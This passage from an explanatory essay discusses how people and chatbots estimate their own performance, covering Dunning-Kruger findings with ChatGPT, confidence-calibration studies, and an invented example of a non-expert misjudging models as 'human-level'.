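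Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which low scorers overrate themselves most, disappeared when people used AI. Their analysis assumes, on a suitable scale, that

self-estimate = (skill + optimism) / noise

Self-estimates rise as fast as skill if noise is 1, and everyone is equally over-optimistic, but if noise is above 1 they rise more slowly than skill, so the least skilled overrate themselves most. The researchers estimated noise at 1.01 for people with ChatGPT and 1.78 for people without AI, whose data came from the earlier study by Jansen and colleagues.

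The simple averages are less clear-cut. The lowest-scoring group with ChatGPT solved 10.8 problems and estimated 15.3, an overestimate of 4.5. The highest-scoring group solved 16 and estimated 17.7, an overestimate of 1.7. The usual pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves more, was perhaps weaker with AI but still present.

ChatGPT also made people's scores more alike. More than half of the participants solved 14 to 16 problems, so there were few differences in skill for their self-estimates to reflect. Even those differences may not have been in logic, since someone could score well by copying ChatGPT's answers. People who said they had more technical knowledge of AI overrated themselves slightly more (a correlation of 0.21).

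People don't always overrate themselves in experiments with AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that 704 participants, on average, underestimated their scores on a six-question final test, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with ordinary AI help. The differences between groups could be due to chance.

### Asking the model how well it did

A user who can't mark an answer might ask the model how sure it is. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people's confidence with that of chatbots on five tasks. In one, they had 15 seconds to say what each of 20 rough sketches showed. Another was a trivia quiz of 22 questions, each with two possible answers. The table gives average scores, with estimates from before and after each task:

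| Task and test-taker | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: people | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Sketches: Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia: people | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| Trivia: ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Trivia: Gemini | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia: Claude Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |

Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 and then became more confident. A person who had failed that badly would surely have noticed. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn how well they did from the experience of doing a task, such as the feeling of struggling for an answer, and that chatbots can't learn this way.

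The trivia results don't fit that explanation very well. People's estimates got worse after the quiz, falling below the 11 right answers they could expect from guessing, while Claude Sonnet's estimates got better. The averages also make people look better calibrated than they were, because some people estimated too high and others too low. A typical person's first estimate was wrong by 3.5 questions, compared with 2.2 for Sonnet.

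These chatbots are all out of date, but newer work describes a problem that better calibration alone wouldn't solve. Suppose a model gets 75% of questions right and says it is 75% sure of every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of factual questions and finds that models give a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. That isn't enough for many uses. A model in this range that gets 25% of questions wrong would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

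Models' stated confidence can be even less helpful. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) tested four AI systems on 237 questions. Gemini 2.0 Pro gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 204 of its 205 right answers, but also to 30 of its 32 wrong ones. A user who accepted only answers with those high scores would have been right 87.2% of the time, compared with 86.5% for accepting every answer. Li and colleagues also found that internal confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones in the tests with repeated challenges.

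People's confidence in their own answers is just as uneven. Cash and colleagues found that people were more confident in a right answer than a wrong one 83% of the time with sketches, but only 55% of the time in the trivia quiz. Fernandes and colleagues found a figure of 62% for the logic problems that people solved with ChatGPT.

### "It's about as good as me"

Suppose Tom has read a few popular books on chemistry. He asks a model some chemistry questions, finds that it does about as well as he would, and calls it human-level.

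Here are some invented scores for Tom, three models and a professional chemist, with ten questions at each level:

| Test-taker | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Model A | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Model B | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Model C | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Chemist | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Tom can mark only the basic questions, so he thinks A and B are both about as good as he is. He is right about A, but calling it "human-level" will mislead anyone who takes that to mean as good as a chemist. He badly underrates B, which is slightly better than the chemist. He underrates C even more, because he sees it fail at things he finds easy and never finds out that it can do things he can't.

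Tom assumes that chemistry ability lies on a single line, with himself at one point and the AI at another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this the linear model of intelligence. C does not fit this model.

Tom may also overestimate his own knowledge. Low scorers tend to overrate themselves, and people often think they can explain things they can't. If Tom believes he knows as much as a chemistry graduate, he will think A does too.

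Tom's marking can be wrong as well. Suppose he shares a common misconception about one basic question in ten. He will give a perfect model 9 out of 10, and a model that repeats the common misconceptions 10 out of 10. He could also make the opposite error by reading a fluent answer and deciding it's what he would have said. Writing down his own answers first would prevent that, but it wouldn't correct his misconceptions.

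The chemist could tell A from B by asking a few intermediate questions. She could also ask why an answer is right, change one condition in the problem, and see which step goes wrong. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) suggests how much such questions can matter. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA, but only 25% on a set of 60 research tasks written by scientists in their own specialities. The research tasks are not multiple choice. Each is worth ten points, with credit for intermediate steps, and a model needs seven points to pass.

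That drop exaggerates the model's weakness. OpenAI discarded some tasks because its own models could do them. It also reported no human score, so specialists might have done badly too. GPT-5.2 is now a year old as well. But someone who had seen only the 92% would have had no reason to expect such a low score on work in the same sciences.

Specialists make mistakes too, as GPQA's validators did, and people with more education tend to overrate how well they can explain topics in their field. A chemist who keeps asking harder questions will also eventually find one that any given model can't answer, as she would with a colleague. She can make the test fairer by writing down her questions and answers in advance and putting the same questions to another chemist. If the other chemist fails at the same point as the model, she has no reason to conclude that the model knows less chemistry than a chemist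 does.
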